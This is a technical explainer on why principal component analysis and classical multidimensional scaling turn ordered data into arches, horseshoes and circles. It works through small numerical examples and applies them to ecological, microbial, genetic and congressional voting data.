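# Horseshoe and sinusoid artifacts in principal component projections

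## What PCA computes and what "artifact" means here

Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces a table with many columns to a few new columns, keeping as much of the variation between the rows as possible. Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling developed it in the early twentieth century. Most empirical sciences now use it, often to plot data that have too many dimensions to plot directly. When the rows of the table have a natural order (sites along a river, years, successive states of a neural network in training), the plot often shows a smooth curve: an arch, a horseshoe whose ends turn inwards, a spiral, or a looping figure known as a Lissajous curve. Such curves appear even when the data contain no cycle and only one thing varies along the order.

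Researchers in several fields found the pattern and named it independently. Ecologists call it the arch and archaeologists call it the horseshoe. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) note in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods* that psychologists call it the Guttman effect. The pattern has come up again in research on the internal workings of language models, where published PCA plots show days of the year or historical years lying on curves. The conclusions such a plot can support depend on what PCA does to ordered data, which we can work out with a little linear algebra.

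### From a table to component scores

Measuring p variables on each of n objects gives a matrix X with n rows and p columns, in which each object is a point in p-dimensional space. PCA first centres the data by subtracting each column's mean from that column, which moves the centre of the cloud of points to the origin. The covariance matrix of the centred X is S = XᵀX/(n − 1), where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. S records how strongly each pair of columns varies together.

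PCA finds the direction along which the points spread most. A direction is a list a of p weights whose squares sum to one, and the variance of the points along it is aᵀSa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the condition Sa = λa, which the best direction must meet. This means that a is an eigenvector of S, a direction that multiplication by S stretches without turning. The stretching factor λ is its eigenvalue and equals the variance along a. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is PC1. PC2 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to PC1, PC3 is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to both, and so on. An object's component score is its coordinate along one of these directions, a weighted sum of its centred measurements. A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The sign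 of each component is arbitrary, so an arch that opens downwards in one program may open upwards in another.

Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate the method with nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. PC1 accounts for 78.8% of the variance and corresponds to overall size. PC2 accounts for 16.7% and contrasts the length of a tooth with its height and width, so it describes shape. Most users read a PCA plot this way, taking each axis to represent one property. This works for the teeth because teeth of the same size vary in shape.

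The habit can fail with ordered data because scores on different components are uncorrelated but not necessarily independent. The covariance between the scores on two components a and b is aᵀSb = λaᵀb, where λ is the eigenvalue of b, and this is zero because the directions are at right angles. Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relation, so PC2 can still be an exact function of PC1, as when the points lie on a parabola and are spread symmetrically about its axis.

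### The same scores from inner products and distances

The covariance matrix compares the columns of X, while the Gram matrix, G = XXᵀ with X centred, compares the rows. Each entry of G is the inner product of two objects, which is positive when they lie on the same side of the centre and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Both matrices lead to the same scores. If XᵀXa = μa, then multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xa) = μ(Xa), so the list of scores Xa is an eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue μ, which is (n − 1) times the variance λ. The squared length of Xa is aᵀXᵀXa = μ, so multiplying a unit eigenvector of G by √μ gives the component scores without computing a covariance.

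This route is more revealing for ordered data because an eigenvector of G has one entry per object, so an analyst can plot it directly against the order. The original columns, whether species counts, votes or network weights, affect the eigenvectors only through the similarities they produce between objects. Fields with no data in common can therefore get the same curves.

Classical multidimensional scaling, which ecologists call principal coordinate analysis, starts from a table of distances. It squares the distances, centres the rows and columns, and multiplies by −1/2. The result is a Gram matrix, whose scaled eigenvectors serve as coordinates. If the distances are Euclidean distances between the rows of X, these coordinates are the PCA scores. The lecture notes *6.1 Classical MDS* contain a short proof.

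Neither procedure can bend a straight line. PCA is a linear projection, so if the points lie at positions t along a line, each component's score is a fixed multiple of t plus a constant. After centring, only one direction has any variance, and PC2 is zero throughout. *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling* (2024), a demonstration from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), uses 41 evenly spaced points on a straight line in 24 dimensions. Classical scaling of the exact distances returned a straight line. When the demonstration shortened the large distances and left the small ones nearly unchanged, the same procedure produced a horseshoe, so the bend came from the altered distances.

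An arch in a PCA plot therefore means that the points lie on a bent path in the original space or, for classical scaling, in the space implied by the distances. The plot is an accurate projection of that path. Readers make a mistake when they interpret the bend as a second variable, a reversal of the process, or a cycle.

### Four points and three steps

Four points are enough to show the whole effect. A path starts at the corner A = (0, 0, 0) of a cube and takes one unit step along each axis in turn, to B = (1, 0, 0), C = (1, 1, 0) and D = (1, 1, 1). The steps are at right angles to each other, and the path never turns back because no coordinate decreases.

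By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two of these points equals the number of steps between them: 1, 2 or 3. On a straight walk with the same steps it would be 1, 4 or 9. All the bending is in that difference. The mean of the four points is (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), and subtracting it and taking inner products gives the centred Gram matrix:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
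| B | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| C | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| D | −0.625 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Classical scaling gives the same numbers from the distances alone. The squared distances from A are 0, 1, 2 and 3, with mean 1.5, and the mean of the whole table is 1.25, so the entry for A with itself is −½(0 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1.25) = 0.875.

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1.707, 0.5 and 0.293, plus a zero that centring always leaves behind. They sum to 2.5, so the components hold 68%, 20% and 12% of the variance. Scaling each unit eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the scores:

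| Point | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.854 | 0.354 | 0.146 |
| B | 0.354 | −0.354 | −0.354 |
| C | −0.354 | −0.354 | 0.354 |
| D | −0.854 | 0.354 | −0.146 |

The PC1 scores follow the order of the points. The PC2 scores drop and then return to their starting value, so plotting PC2 against PC1 gives an arch, with all four points on the parabola PC2 = 1.17 × PC1² − 0.5. Yet A and D, which have the same PC2 score, are the farthest apart in the original space, at a distance of √3 (about 1.73).

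PC2 has weights of −0.707, 0 and 0.707 on the three axes, so it is the third coordinate minus the first, multiplied by 0.707. At A the walker has taken neither the first step nor the last, at D it has taken both, and in between it has taken only the first. The difference therefore goes from 0 to −1 and back to 0, although neither coordinate ever decreases. Any process in which some things change early and others late contains a contrast of this kind.

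The return is compulsory, and the zero correlation with PC1 is what compels it. Write s for the PC2 scores. Zero correlation requires

0.854 (s_A − s_D) + 0.354 (s_B − s_C) = 0.

If PC2 fell steadily from A to D, the first bracket would be positive and the second at least zero, so their sum could not be zero. The same argument rules out a steady rise. Therefore, whenever the PC1 scores follow the order of the points, PC2 must change direction somewhere, however many points there are.

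Being uncorrelated with PC1 does not determine how often PC2 turns, since PC3 is also uncorrelated with PC1 and turns twice. PC2 comes before PC3 because a pattern of scores has high variance when points with a positive inner product get scores of the same sign, and each extra turn separates some neighbours. The position of the fold follows from symmetry. The Gram matrix above is the same whether we number the points from A or from D, and de Leeuw (2008), in *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling*, proves that a matrix with this property has only two kinds of eigenvector, symmetric and antisymmetric about the middle of the order. De Leeuw also shows that if similarities shrink by a constant factor with each step, then after centring the first eigenvector is antisymmetric with one sign change and the second is symmetric. PC1 and PC2 of the four points have the same form. PC1 separates the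 two halves of the order, and PC2 folds the order at its middle and lays one half on the other. With many points, as in a long random walk, the later components keep folding the order and come close to sinusoids.

### Three readings of a curved plot

"Artifact" entered this literature as a dismissal. Hill and Gauch (1980), in *Detrended correspondence analysis*, designed a method to flatten the arches that ecologists kept finding in their plots, and called the arch "a mathematical artifact, corresponding to no real structure in the data". For the four points, this is half right. There is no second variable for an ecologist to find, but the path is bent, and no rotation can make it straight. Here, a curve is an artifact when its shape follows from order and smoothness alone and someone gives it a further meaning.

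*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) uses "artifact" differently. It argues that curved representations in language models are "not merely geometric artifacts", because moving a model's internal state along the curve changed its output smoothly, for instance when it described temperatures in words. This is good evidence that the model uses position along the curve, but it doesn't show why the curve bends. Temperatures have a single order from cold to hot, and a curve that bends only because of that order would pass the same test.

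Three readings of a curved plot need to stay apart, and each has a name from here on.

The four points are an example of an *order-only bend*. The plot supports concluding that the objects have an order and that neighbours in it are alike, but PC2 adds no information about an object beyond its place in that order. The arch also does not identify the process that bent the path. Podani and Miklos (2002), in *Resemblance coefficients and the horseshoe effect in principal coordinates analysis*, found that species which peak somewhere along a long environmental gradient always produce an arch or horseshoe, but that seeing such a curve is not generally enough to infer that the species follow this pattern.

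In a *two-variable bend*, the curve carries information about something besides the order. Van der Maarel made this point in *On the Interpretability of Ordination Diagrams*, a reply to Hill and Gauch in the same journal volume. Van der Maarel argued that a single slope can contain several gradients for the plants, and gave two field studies as examples. Plant communities on the Great Dyke, in what is now Zimbabwe, formed an arch along a gradient where soil moisture fell, then heavy metals rose sharply, and then moisture increased again. On a Swedish lake shore, 38 successive plots formed a horseshoe, and the controlling factor changed down the shore, from soil moisture to the length of flooding to the depth of the water.

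The arches are weak evidence for that, though it may well be true of both places. Moisture on the Great Dyke falls and then rises along the order, so it would correlate with PC2 even if PC2 were only the folded order. Van der Maarel also reports that when analysts cut a limestone grassland gradient into parts, the parts again showed a horseshoe, though a weaker one. A change of controlling factor between parts would not by itself produce a horseshoe within them, but a bend that comes from order alone would recur, because each part is also an ordered series. Convincing evidence that a bend reflects two variables would be sites at the same place in the order that differ on PC2, or a measured variable that predicts PC2 better than the folded order does.

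A *closed loop* is a path whose end is next to its beginning. Whiteley (2025) applies PCA to 72 photographs taken from a full circle of camera angles, so their order is a closed loop. The days of the year also form a closed loop, and according to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them in a model) often form a circle under PCA. Historical years have two separate ends, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) predicts an open curve for them, though the curve's components also oscillate.

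A two-dimensional plot is unreliable for judging whether a path closes. On a plot of PC3 against PC2, the path from A to D crosses itself and looks like a nearly closed loop, with its ends 0.29 apart, closer than any two neighbours. But the full gap between A and D is 1.73, and it lies almost entirely along PC1, which that plot leaves out. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), an essay on PCA plots of long paths, warns against the same mistake, saying that a walker who sees the spirals might worry about "walking in circles". To check whether a path closes, one can compare the distance between its ends with the distance between neighbours, both measured in the full space. In the lecture notes' worked example, four points sit at the corners of a square around a fifth at its centre. Going round the square, the last corner is as far from the first as from the one before it, and the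 two non-zero eigenvalues are both 2, where the open path had 1.707 and 0.5.

De Leeuw mentions a 1967 study of political data in which the usual curve from left to right folded into an ellipse, with the two extremes meeting. An ellipse in two dimensions can arise whether or not the far left and the far right resemble each other, so their resemblance has to be judged from the dissimilarity between them in the original data.

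## Arches in ecology: distances that stop growing

Psychologists found the arch early, in questionnaire data. The American psychologist Louis Guttman studied scales whose statements run from mild to strong, so that anyone who agrees with one statement also agrees with all the milder ones. With three such statements, a person can agree with none, the mildest, the two mildest, or all three. Written as zeros and ones, these four patterns are the corners A, B, C and D of the path along the cube. De Leeuw credits Guttman with showing in 1950 that correspondence analysis, a relative of PCA for tables of counts, produces curved dimensions from a perfect scale of this kind. The French statisticians around Jean-Paul Benzécri saw the curve so often that they named it the Guttman effect.

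Archaeologists encountered the arch while dating graves. Graves that contain the same types of object probably date from about the same time, so archaeologists can try to put a cemetery's graves in date order by comparing their contents, which is called seriation. In 1971 the statistician David Kendall published an analysis of a Celtic cemetery at Münsingen-Rain in Switzerland. RDocumentation's *Munsingen* describes the data as a table with 59 rows for graves and 70 columns for artefacts, with a 1 wherever a grave contains the artefact. Kendall's scaling method, HORSHU, was named after the horseshoe shape it produced. *Seriation* (2017), a chapter in an archaeology textbook, gives Kendall's explanation that measures of distance generally have a maximum, and two graves with no types in common are at that maximum whether decades or centuries separate them. The chapter calls this a horizon effect.

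Ecologists use the same kind of table, with sites in place of graves and species in place of artefacts. Each species prefers certain conditions, so species appear, become common and disappear again as one walks uphill or from dry ground to wet. Diaconis and colleagues mention a survey of 10 km squares in Belgium in which a gradient close to altitude produced "an extraordinary horseshoe effect". They also mention counts of species around Boomer Lake that bent with distance from the water.

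Microbial data make the problem worse because most microbes are absent from most samples. *Applications and Comparison of Dimensionality Reduction Methods for Microbiome Data* (Armstrong, Rahman and colleagues, 2022) reports that tables from the usual sequencing method often have fewer than 10% nonzero entries, and that this share tends to fall as researchers add samples, often to well below 1%. *Multivariate analyses in microbial ecology* (Ramette, 2007) recommends PCA only for very short gradients, where the same species live nearly everywhere and only their abundances change. In Ramette's search of titles and abstracts, however, PCA made up 38% of the multivariate analyses in studies of bacteria.

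### What a diagonal band does to distances

Morton, Toran and colleagues (2017) simulated a simplified table in *Uncovering the Horseshoe Effect in Microbial Analyses*. Each sample contains ten species, each with an abundance of 1/10. Each successive sample loses one species and gains another, so when the samples and species are in order, the nonzero entries form a diagonal band. PCA of this table gives a horseshoe.

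Two samples k places apart (k ≤ 10) differ in 2k species, and each of these adds (1/10)² to the squared Euclidean distance, which is therefore k/50. At k = 10 the samples share no species and the squared distance reaches 0.2, where it stays for all larger k. Morton and colleagues call this saturation. If the gradient were acidity, a very acid soil would be as far from a moderate soil as from an alkaline one. The samples therefore cannot lie along a straight line, because the distance from the first sample would then keep growing.

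Saturation is only one cause of the bend in this path. By the calculation above, the squared distance grows linearly before it levels off, as on the path from A to D, whereas Morton and colleagues describe the distance itself as growing linearly. The first ten steps are already at right angles to each other, and a series short enough for every sample to overlap with every other would still give an arch.

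Saturation adds the turned-in ends that make an arch a horseshoe. A smaller table shows how. Take seven samples with two species each, where sample 1 contains species 1 and 2, sample 2 contains species 2 and 3, and so on, all with an abundance of 1. The squared distance between neighbours is 2, and between any other two samples it is 4. PCA gives these scores:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
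|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.92 | −0.65 |
| PC2 | −0.67 | −0.38 | 0.54 | 1.04 | 0.54 | −0.38 | −0.67 |

PC1 no longer follows the order of the samples, since samples 1 and 3 have the same score. This happens because each PC1 score in this table equals the sum of the neighbours' scores divided by 1.41. Sample 2 has two neighbours, so its score is (0.65 + 0.65)/1.41 = 0.92. Sample 1 has only one, so its score is 0.92/1.41 = 0.65. The end samples lie closer to the centre of PC1 because they have a neighbour on only one side.

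The plot also makes the two extremes look related. On the plot, sample 1 is 1.31 from sample 7 and 1.83 from sample 4, though both distances are exactly 2 in the data. The effect grows with the length of the series. With 100 samples instead of seven, the first sample's PC1 score would be about 6% of the largest, and its PC2 score would equal the last sample's, so the horseshoe would look almost like a closed loop. In the demonstration from EMBL, capping the distances more severely also bent the horseshoe further.

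### The choice of resemblance measure

Ecologists rarely use plain Euclidean distance. They have dozens of resemblance measures, and a path that bends under one can be straight under another. The Manhattan distance, for example, sums the absolute differences between two samples. Along the path from A to D it gives 1, 2 and 3, and classical scaling of those distances produces a straight line.

Podani and Miklos systematically compared measures on different kinds of gradient. They found that a change in the number of species alone, which is the only change between A and D, can produce a horseshoe under many measures, though notably not under the Manhattan distance. However, the Manhattan distance does not help with a diagonal band. In the simulated table, it rises by 0.2 with each step until it reaches 2 after ten steps, then stays there.

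Several popular measures also bend linear data. Bray–Curtis dissimilarity, for example, divides the summed differences between two samples by their total abundance. Suppose one species has abundances of 1, 2 and 3 at three sites. The dissimilarities are 1/3 between the first two sites, 1/5 between the last two, and 1/2 between the first and third. If the sites lay on a straight line, the third number would be the sum of the other two, about 0.53. It is smaller, so the sites form a triangle, even though only the abundance of one species changes.

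Horseshoes also don't require species to peak in the middle of the gradient. Van der Maarel observed that bell-shaped responses were almost an exception in European vegetation tables and wedge shapes were frequent, yet some of the same data sets gave clear horseshoes. This fits the path from A to D, where things appear and never disappear.

Podani and Miklos call the arch a mathematical necessity in all these cases and reserve the word artifact for distortions that analysts introduce by treating the distances wrongly before extracting eigenvectors. They also tried a partial remedy, raising the distances to a higher power than the square that classical scaling normally uses. The help page for a statistics program from the University of Oslo lists 4 or 6 as exponents for this purpose. Between A and D the distances are 1, √2 and √3, and their fourth powers are 1, 4 and 9, which are exactly the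 squared distances between evenly spaced points on a straight line. A higher power can correct slow growth in this way, but it cannot undo saturation, because if all samples without shared species are at the same distance, they remain so after any exponent. Podani and Miklos recommend the remedy only alongside a standard analysis.

### Soils, mice and a distance that keeps growing

Morton and colleagues looked for the band in two real data sets. The first consists of 88 soil samples from across the United States, collected for an earlier study of soil bacteria. Correspondence analysis put the samples on a horseshoe in order of pH. Chi-squared distance, which this analysis uses, rose steeply from the most acid sample through pH 3 and 4 and began to level off at pH 5. When they sorted the samples by pH, and the bacterial types by the average pH at which they occurred, a rough diagonal band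 appeared, with few types present at both ends of the pH range.

The second data set follows 120 dead mice decomposing on soil over about eight weeks, with bacteria swabbed from the skin of their heads. When the samples were ordered by time since death, they again formed a horseshoe and the table again showed a band. Two types of bacteria from the family *Chromatiaceae* peaked at 15 days, during active decay, and one from *Rhizobiaceae* peaked at 30 days. The distance was unweighted UniFrac, the share of two communities' combined evolutionary tree that belongs to only one of them, which cannot exceed 1. By the end of the series, the distance was approaching that limit but had not reached it. A horseshoe can therefore appear when a distance levels off, even if it has not stopped growing.

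To test the explanation, Morton and colleagues built a distance that does not saturate, the Earth Mover Band Aware Distance (EMBAD). It arranges the species along the known gradient, treats each sample as a pile of earth spread over them, and measures the work needed to turn one pile into another. In the simulated band table, moving between samples k places apart shifts the whole pile by k places, so their distance is k, however large k becomes. When they applied EMBAD to the soil and mouse data, the horseshoes disappeared.

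They also compared the ends of each gradient with a permutation test, whose pseudo-F statistic is large when distances between two groups are large relative to distances within them. Comparing soils below pH 3 with soils above pH 8 gave a pseudo-F of 3.8 with chi-squared distance and 650.5 with EMBAD. Comparing the first day of decomposition with the last gave 25.5 with UniFrac and 439.8 with EMBAD. All four P values were 0.0004 or lower.

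The horseshoe disappeared, which is good evidence that restoring the missing long distances is enough to straighten the plot. The pseudo-F values are much weaker evidence, because EMBAD is given the species order in advance, based on the same pH values and dates that define the groups, so large distances between the groups are partly built in. The P values barely changed, so the differences were already detectable with the ordinary distances. A stricter test would shuffle the pH values and re-sort the species after each shuffle, so that chance orders got the same advantage as the real one. Because EMBAD needs the order in advance, ecologists cannot use it to find an unknown gradient.

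### Flattening the arch

For much of the time since 1980, ecologists dealt with the arch by removing it from the plot. Hill and Gauch objected that the second axis of correspondence analysis was often a folded copy of the first, and that the method squeezed samples together at the ends of the first axis. Both problems follow from how the method works. It gives every species an arbitrary score, scores each sample by the average of its species, rescores each species by the average of its samples, and repeats until the scores settle. The second axis has to be uncorrelated with the first, so it folds the order of samples along the first, as PC2 does.

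Detrended correspondence analysis cuts the first axis into segments and shifts the second-axis scores so that they average zero within each segment. This flattens the arch by construction, and a further rescaling evens out the spacing along the first axis. In tests on simulated and field data, Hill and Gauch found the results easier to interpret than those of the older methods.

Critics object that the result depends on arbitrary choices, such as the number of segments, which can change the plot, especially when there are few samples. A more basic problem is that detrending removes any pattern that follows the fold, whatever its source. On the Great Dyke, it would flatten the second axis whether that axis reflected moisture or was only a fold, and an ecologist could not tell from the flattened plot which it had been.

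Another response is to leave the arch alone. Ramette reports the view that it is expected wherever species turn over quickly, and that a plot is valid if its samples fall in a meaningful order along the arch. Morton and colleagues go further and call horseshoes useful, because they indicate communities in which different species occupy different parts of a gradient.

The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The soil and mouse data are consistent with Hill and Gauch's claim that there is no second variable, and Morton and colleagues are right that the order is real and worth finding. Their horseshoes are evidence of turnover along pH and time, both of which were known beforehand.

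### Correcting the distances

If the long distances cause the arch, correcting them may help. Geneticists make a similar correction for DNA. Two sequences stop becoming less alike after enough mutations, so geneticists use a model of mutation to estimate how much change has really taken place. Morton and colleagues argued that microbial ecology needs similar corrections.

Hoops and Knights (2023), in *LMdist*, proposed Local Manifold distance, a method that does not require knowing the gradient. It keeps short distances and recalculates long ones. It links every pair of samples whose distance is below a chosen radius, and adds the shortest extra links needed if some samples remain unconnected. The new distance between two samples is the length of the shortest route between them along the links. In the seven-sample table, a radius that links only neighbours gives √2 for one step, 2√2 for two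 and 6√2 from end to end, and the horseshoe becomes a straight line. By default, the program tries 50 radii and favours a large one, to keep as many of the original distances as possible.

Hoops and Knights simulated a gradient 1,000 units long, with bell-shaped species curves centred every 10 units. The correction raised the correlation between PC1 and position on the gradient from 0.967 to 0.999. The uncorrected PC1 already gave almost the right order, so the main gain was on PC2, which no longer repeated the gradient.

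They then tried four real gradients. For herbs and shrubs in the Siskiyou Mountains, on the Oregon-California border, the permutation statistic for elevation rose from 36.8 to 92.4. For the gut bacteria of turkeys, the statistic for collection date rose from 23.8 to 57.63, though Hoops and Knights had to leave out the first day's samples and change a default setting. The depth of microbial mats in Baja California correlated with PC1 at 0.941 before and 0.987 after, but the first is a rank correlation and the second an ordinary one, so the difference doesn't measure an improvement.

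The most informative case is a set of soils from North and South America, taken from the same earlier pH study that Morton and colleagues had used. The dissimilarity runs from 0 to 1, and the program set the radius to 0.952. It left every distance below that value unchanged, but the arch still largely disappeared, so the arch came mainly from pairs of soils with dissimilarities close to 1. The rank correlation between community distance and pH difference hardly changed, from 0.73 to 0.74, but PC2 now correlated with the amount of silt and clay (0.51) and with seasonal temperature (0.49). Because the arch no longer occupies PC2, these correlations can support a claim of a second variable. The evidence is moderate, since a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variance in PC2 unexplained and both variables were already significant before the correction.

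A straight plot after this treatment doesn't prove that the original bend was an artifact, because shortest routes unroll any open curve, including one that bends because a second variable changes along it. Hoops and Knights also flattened a "Swiss roll", a sheet of 300 points rolled up in three dimensions, whose curl is a real feature of the data. But a closed loop would survive, because its first and last samples are neighbours and the method would link them.

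### The arch in oat genes

The same band appears in plant genetics. A single nucleotide polymorphism (SNP) is a position in the genome where individuals differ by one letter, and a table of individuals by SNPs looks much like a table of sites by species. In *Consequences of PCA graphs, SNP codings, and PCA variants for elucidating population structure* (2019), Gauch, Qian and colleagues surveyed 125 articles that applied PCA to such data and found an evident arch in about 80% of the graphs. Gauch, who had earlier helped to design detrending, now described the arch as a source of "both problems and opportunities".

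Gauch and colleagues' main example has 635 lines of oats and 1,341 SNPs. PC1 separates spring oats from winter oats, and the points form an arch with many oat lines scattered inside it. They took the arch as a hint that the table might contain a hidden diagonal, so they reordered its rows and columns by the first axis of correspondence analysis. Rare variants then gathered towards two opposite corners. When they shuffled the oat lines separately for each SNP and sorted again, the pattern disappeared, so the sorting had not created it.

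Sorting by PC1 would have worked poorly here. In the seven-sample table, it puts sample 2 first and ties sample 1 with sample 3. Correspondence analysis also produces an arch, but with this kind of data it does not turn the ends inwards, so its first axis keeps the order. The new order of the oats also exposed likely errors. For example, breeders had classified line 128 as a spring oat, but its SNPs have the profile of a winter oat.

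An arch does not prove that there is a diagonal pattern in the data. Gauch and colleagues cite a case in which nine populations on a three-by-three grid produced an arch because two of them had more samples than the rest. The scatter inside the oat arch also suggests that the lines differ in more than one way.

The coding of SNPs can make an arch look like a circle. PCA needs numbers, so an analyst must choose, for each SNP, whether the rare letter or the common one counts as 1. Gauch and colleagues plotted the SNPs from a toy table of 20 individuals and 24 SNPs with a clean diagonal band. When the rare letter was coded as 1 for every SNP, the SNPs formed an arch. When the coding alternated from one SNP to the next, half of the points moved to roughly the opposite side of the origin, and the resulting two arches resembled a circle. The individuals still formed an arch, and the underlying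 gradient still had two ends.

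## Similarity that falls with distance: votes and genetic maps

In a band table, similarity drops to zero once two samples share no species. PCA also produces waves when the similarity between two points depends only on how far apart they are in the order, a weaker condition that far more data sets meet. Legislators close together on the left-right scale tend to vote alike, and neighbouring populations tend to share more gene variants than distant ones. The plot shows a circle, an arch or a horseshoe depending on whether the order forms a closed loop and how quickly similarity falls along it.

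### Closed orders and circles

Suppose each month has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the months before and after it, and 0 with all others. December and January are neighbours, so each row of the Gram matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant.

Multiplying this matrix by a list of twelve scores replaces each month's score with itself plus half the score of each neighbour. Let the scores follow a cosine wave with f cycles a year, so that month j scores cos(2πfj/12). Because cos(a − b) + cos(a + b) = 2 cos a cos b, the two neighbours' scores add up to 2 cos(2πf/12) times the month's own score. Multiplication therefore scales every score by 1 + cos(2πf/12), so the wave is an eigenvector and this factor is its eigenvalue. A sine wave with f cycles a year gives the same factor.

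The argument works for any similarity kernel on n points evenly spaced around a loop. If points d places apart have similarity c(d), the factor becomes the sum of c(d) cos(2πfd/n) over all separations d. The kernel affects only the eigenvalues, because every circulant matrix of a given size has the same waves as eigenvectors.

For the months, the waves with one cycle a year have an eigenvalue of 1.87, and those with two cycles have 1.5. The constant list has an eigenvalue of 2, but centring removes it. PC1 and PC2 are therefore a cosine and a sine with one cycle a year. Each explains 19% of the variance, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Because their variances are equal, rotating the axes within that plane gives an equally good solution, so January's position on the circle is arbitrary.

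Slow waves have the largest eigenvalues here because similarity falls with distance. If a shop's daily sales resembled those of a week earlier more than those of the day before, a seven-day wave could have the largest eigenvalue instead.

### Open orders and single waves

Suppose December and January are no longer neighbours. The matrix is still Toeplitz, since its entries depend only on separation, but it no longer wraps around. Nothing changes in the middle of the year, but January and December each lose a neighbour. Multiplying most waves by the matrix now gives the wrong scores for those two months, so these waves are no longer eigenvectors.

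A wave is still an eigenvector only if it would be zero at the missing neighbours, month 0 and month 13. This leaves only the sine waves sin(πfj/13), with eigenvalues 1 + cos(πf/13). The eigenvalues are all different, so they no longer come in equal pairs. The PC1 scores of the seven-sample table in the last section are a wave of this kind, one full cycle of a sine between imaginary samples 0 and 8.

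With most other kernels the eigenvectors are only approximately sinusoids, but the approximation is good when the series is long compared with the kernel's width. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* explains this intuitively by treating multiplication by a Toeplitz matrix as a convolution, which replaces each score with a weighted sum of the scores around it, using the same weights at every position. Away from the ends, this changes a sinusoid's amplitude but not its frequency.

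### Solving the exponential kernel

Similarity often fades gradually. A standard model gives two points x and y on a line from −1 to 1 the similarity e^(−|x−y|/s). The number s is the range of the kernel, the separation at which similarity has fallen to 37%. With very many evenly spaced points, multiplication by the matrix becomes an integral, and an eigenvector becomes a function f that satisfies

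∫ e^(−|x−y|/s) f(y) dy = λ f(x), with y running from −1 to 1.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* gives a full solution, including the effect of centring. The main step is to differentiate both sides twice. The kernel has a sharp peak at y = x, and differentiating across the peak brings f itself out of the integral:

λf″ = λf/s² − 2f/s.

This rearranges to f″ = −k²f, where λ = 2s/(1 + s²k²). A function whose second derivative is a fixed negative multiple of itself is a sinusoid. Since the line is symmetric about 0, each solution is either sin(kx) or cos(kx), and centring subtracts a constant from the cosines.

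The ends of the line determine k. At x = 1 every other point lies on the same side, which forces the slope there to be f′(1) = −f(1)/s. Substituting sin(kx) gives tan k = −sk. The smallest positive solution has the largest variance, so PC1 is sin(kx) with

k = π − arctan(sk).

To solve this, one can guess k, compute the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. For s = 2, a first guess of 2 gives 1.82 and then 1.84, where the value settles. The table compares a long-range kernel with a short-range one.

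| | s = 2 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two ends | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| k for PC1 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| Where PC1 peaks | x = ±0.86 | x = ±0.59 |
| End score as a share of the peak | 96.5% | 47% |
| k for PC2 | 3.19 | 3.84 |
| Variance on PC1 and PC2 | 52% and 18% | 19% and 15% |

With s = 2, the plot is an arch whose ends barely turn in. With s = 0.2, PC1 peaks well before the end of the order and then drops by more than half, which makes a pronounced horseshoe. The PC1 score at the end of the order is sk/√(1 + s²k²) times its peak. This ratio approaches 1 as s grows and 0 as s shrinks, so the arch gradually turns into a horseshoe as the order becomes long compared with the range of the kernel.

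Cutting an order in half doubles the range of similarity relative to the order's length. If s is 0.2 for the whole order, each half behaves like an order with s = 0.4, and the end score rises from 47% to 69% of the peak. This explains why van der Maarel reported a weaker horseshoe in parts of a limestone grassland gradient than in the whole.

A short range can also make an open order look closed. With s = 0.2, the first two components have similar variances, almost like the sine and cosine components of a closed order. The two ends are 0.49 apart on the plot, where the curve is 1.04 across at its widest, but they are 1.41 apart in the full space, the greatest distance this kernel allows. Similar variances on PC1 and PC2 are therefore poor evidence of a closed loop.

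The sinusoids are exact for a finite number of points, as de Leeuw shows with mathematics that dates from 1953 or earlier. If similarity shrinks by a factor ρ with each step, the inverse of the similarity matrix has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. Each score in an eigenvector, away from the ends, is then a fixed multiple of the sum of its two neighbours. Sinusoids have this property, which also gave the solution in the months example.

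The same matrix can describe columns instead of rows, for example when each measurement correlates most with those next to it. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) uses this matrix to explain why regression weights on such measurements often swing between positive and negative. Ordinary least squares amplifies the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, and those eigenvectors have the highest frequencies.

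### Twin horseshoes in the House of Representatives

Diaconis and colleagues analyzed 669 of the 671 roll calls held by the US House of Representatives in 2005, leaving out the first two, a call of the House and the election of the Speaker. They kept the 401 members who had voted on at least 90% of those 669: 220 Republicans, 180 Democrats and one independent. The distance d between two members was the average absolute difference between their votes, which is roughly the share of roll calls on which they disagreed. Diaconis and colleagues considered short distances more meaningful than long ones, so they replaced d with the proximity 1 − e^(−d), which is close to d when d is small and grows more slowly after that.

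Their mathematical model treats these proximities as squared distances. Centring then removes the constant 1 and leaves e^(−d) as the similarity. If the members are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and d is the distance between two of them, this is the exponential kernel with s = 2, since the line from −1 to 1 is twice as long. Diaconis and colleagues proved that sin(3.67(x − ½)), and cos(6.39(x − ½)) minus a constant, are approximate eigenvectors for n members, with an error that shrinks as 1/n. The frequencies are twice the values of k in the table because the scale is half as long.

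They justified the distance with a simple model of voting. Each bill has a cut-point on the scale, and members on opposite sides of it vote in opposite ways. If the cut-points are spread uniformly at random, the share of bills that divide two members approaches the distance between them on the scale as the number of bills grows.

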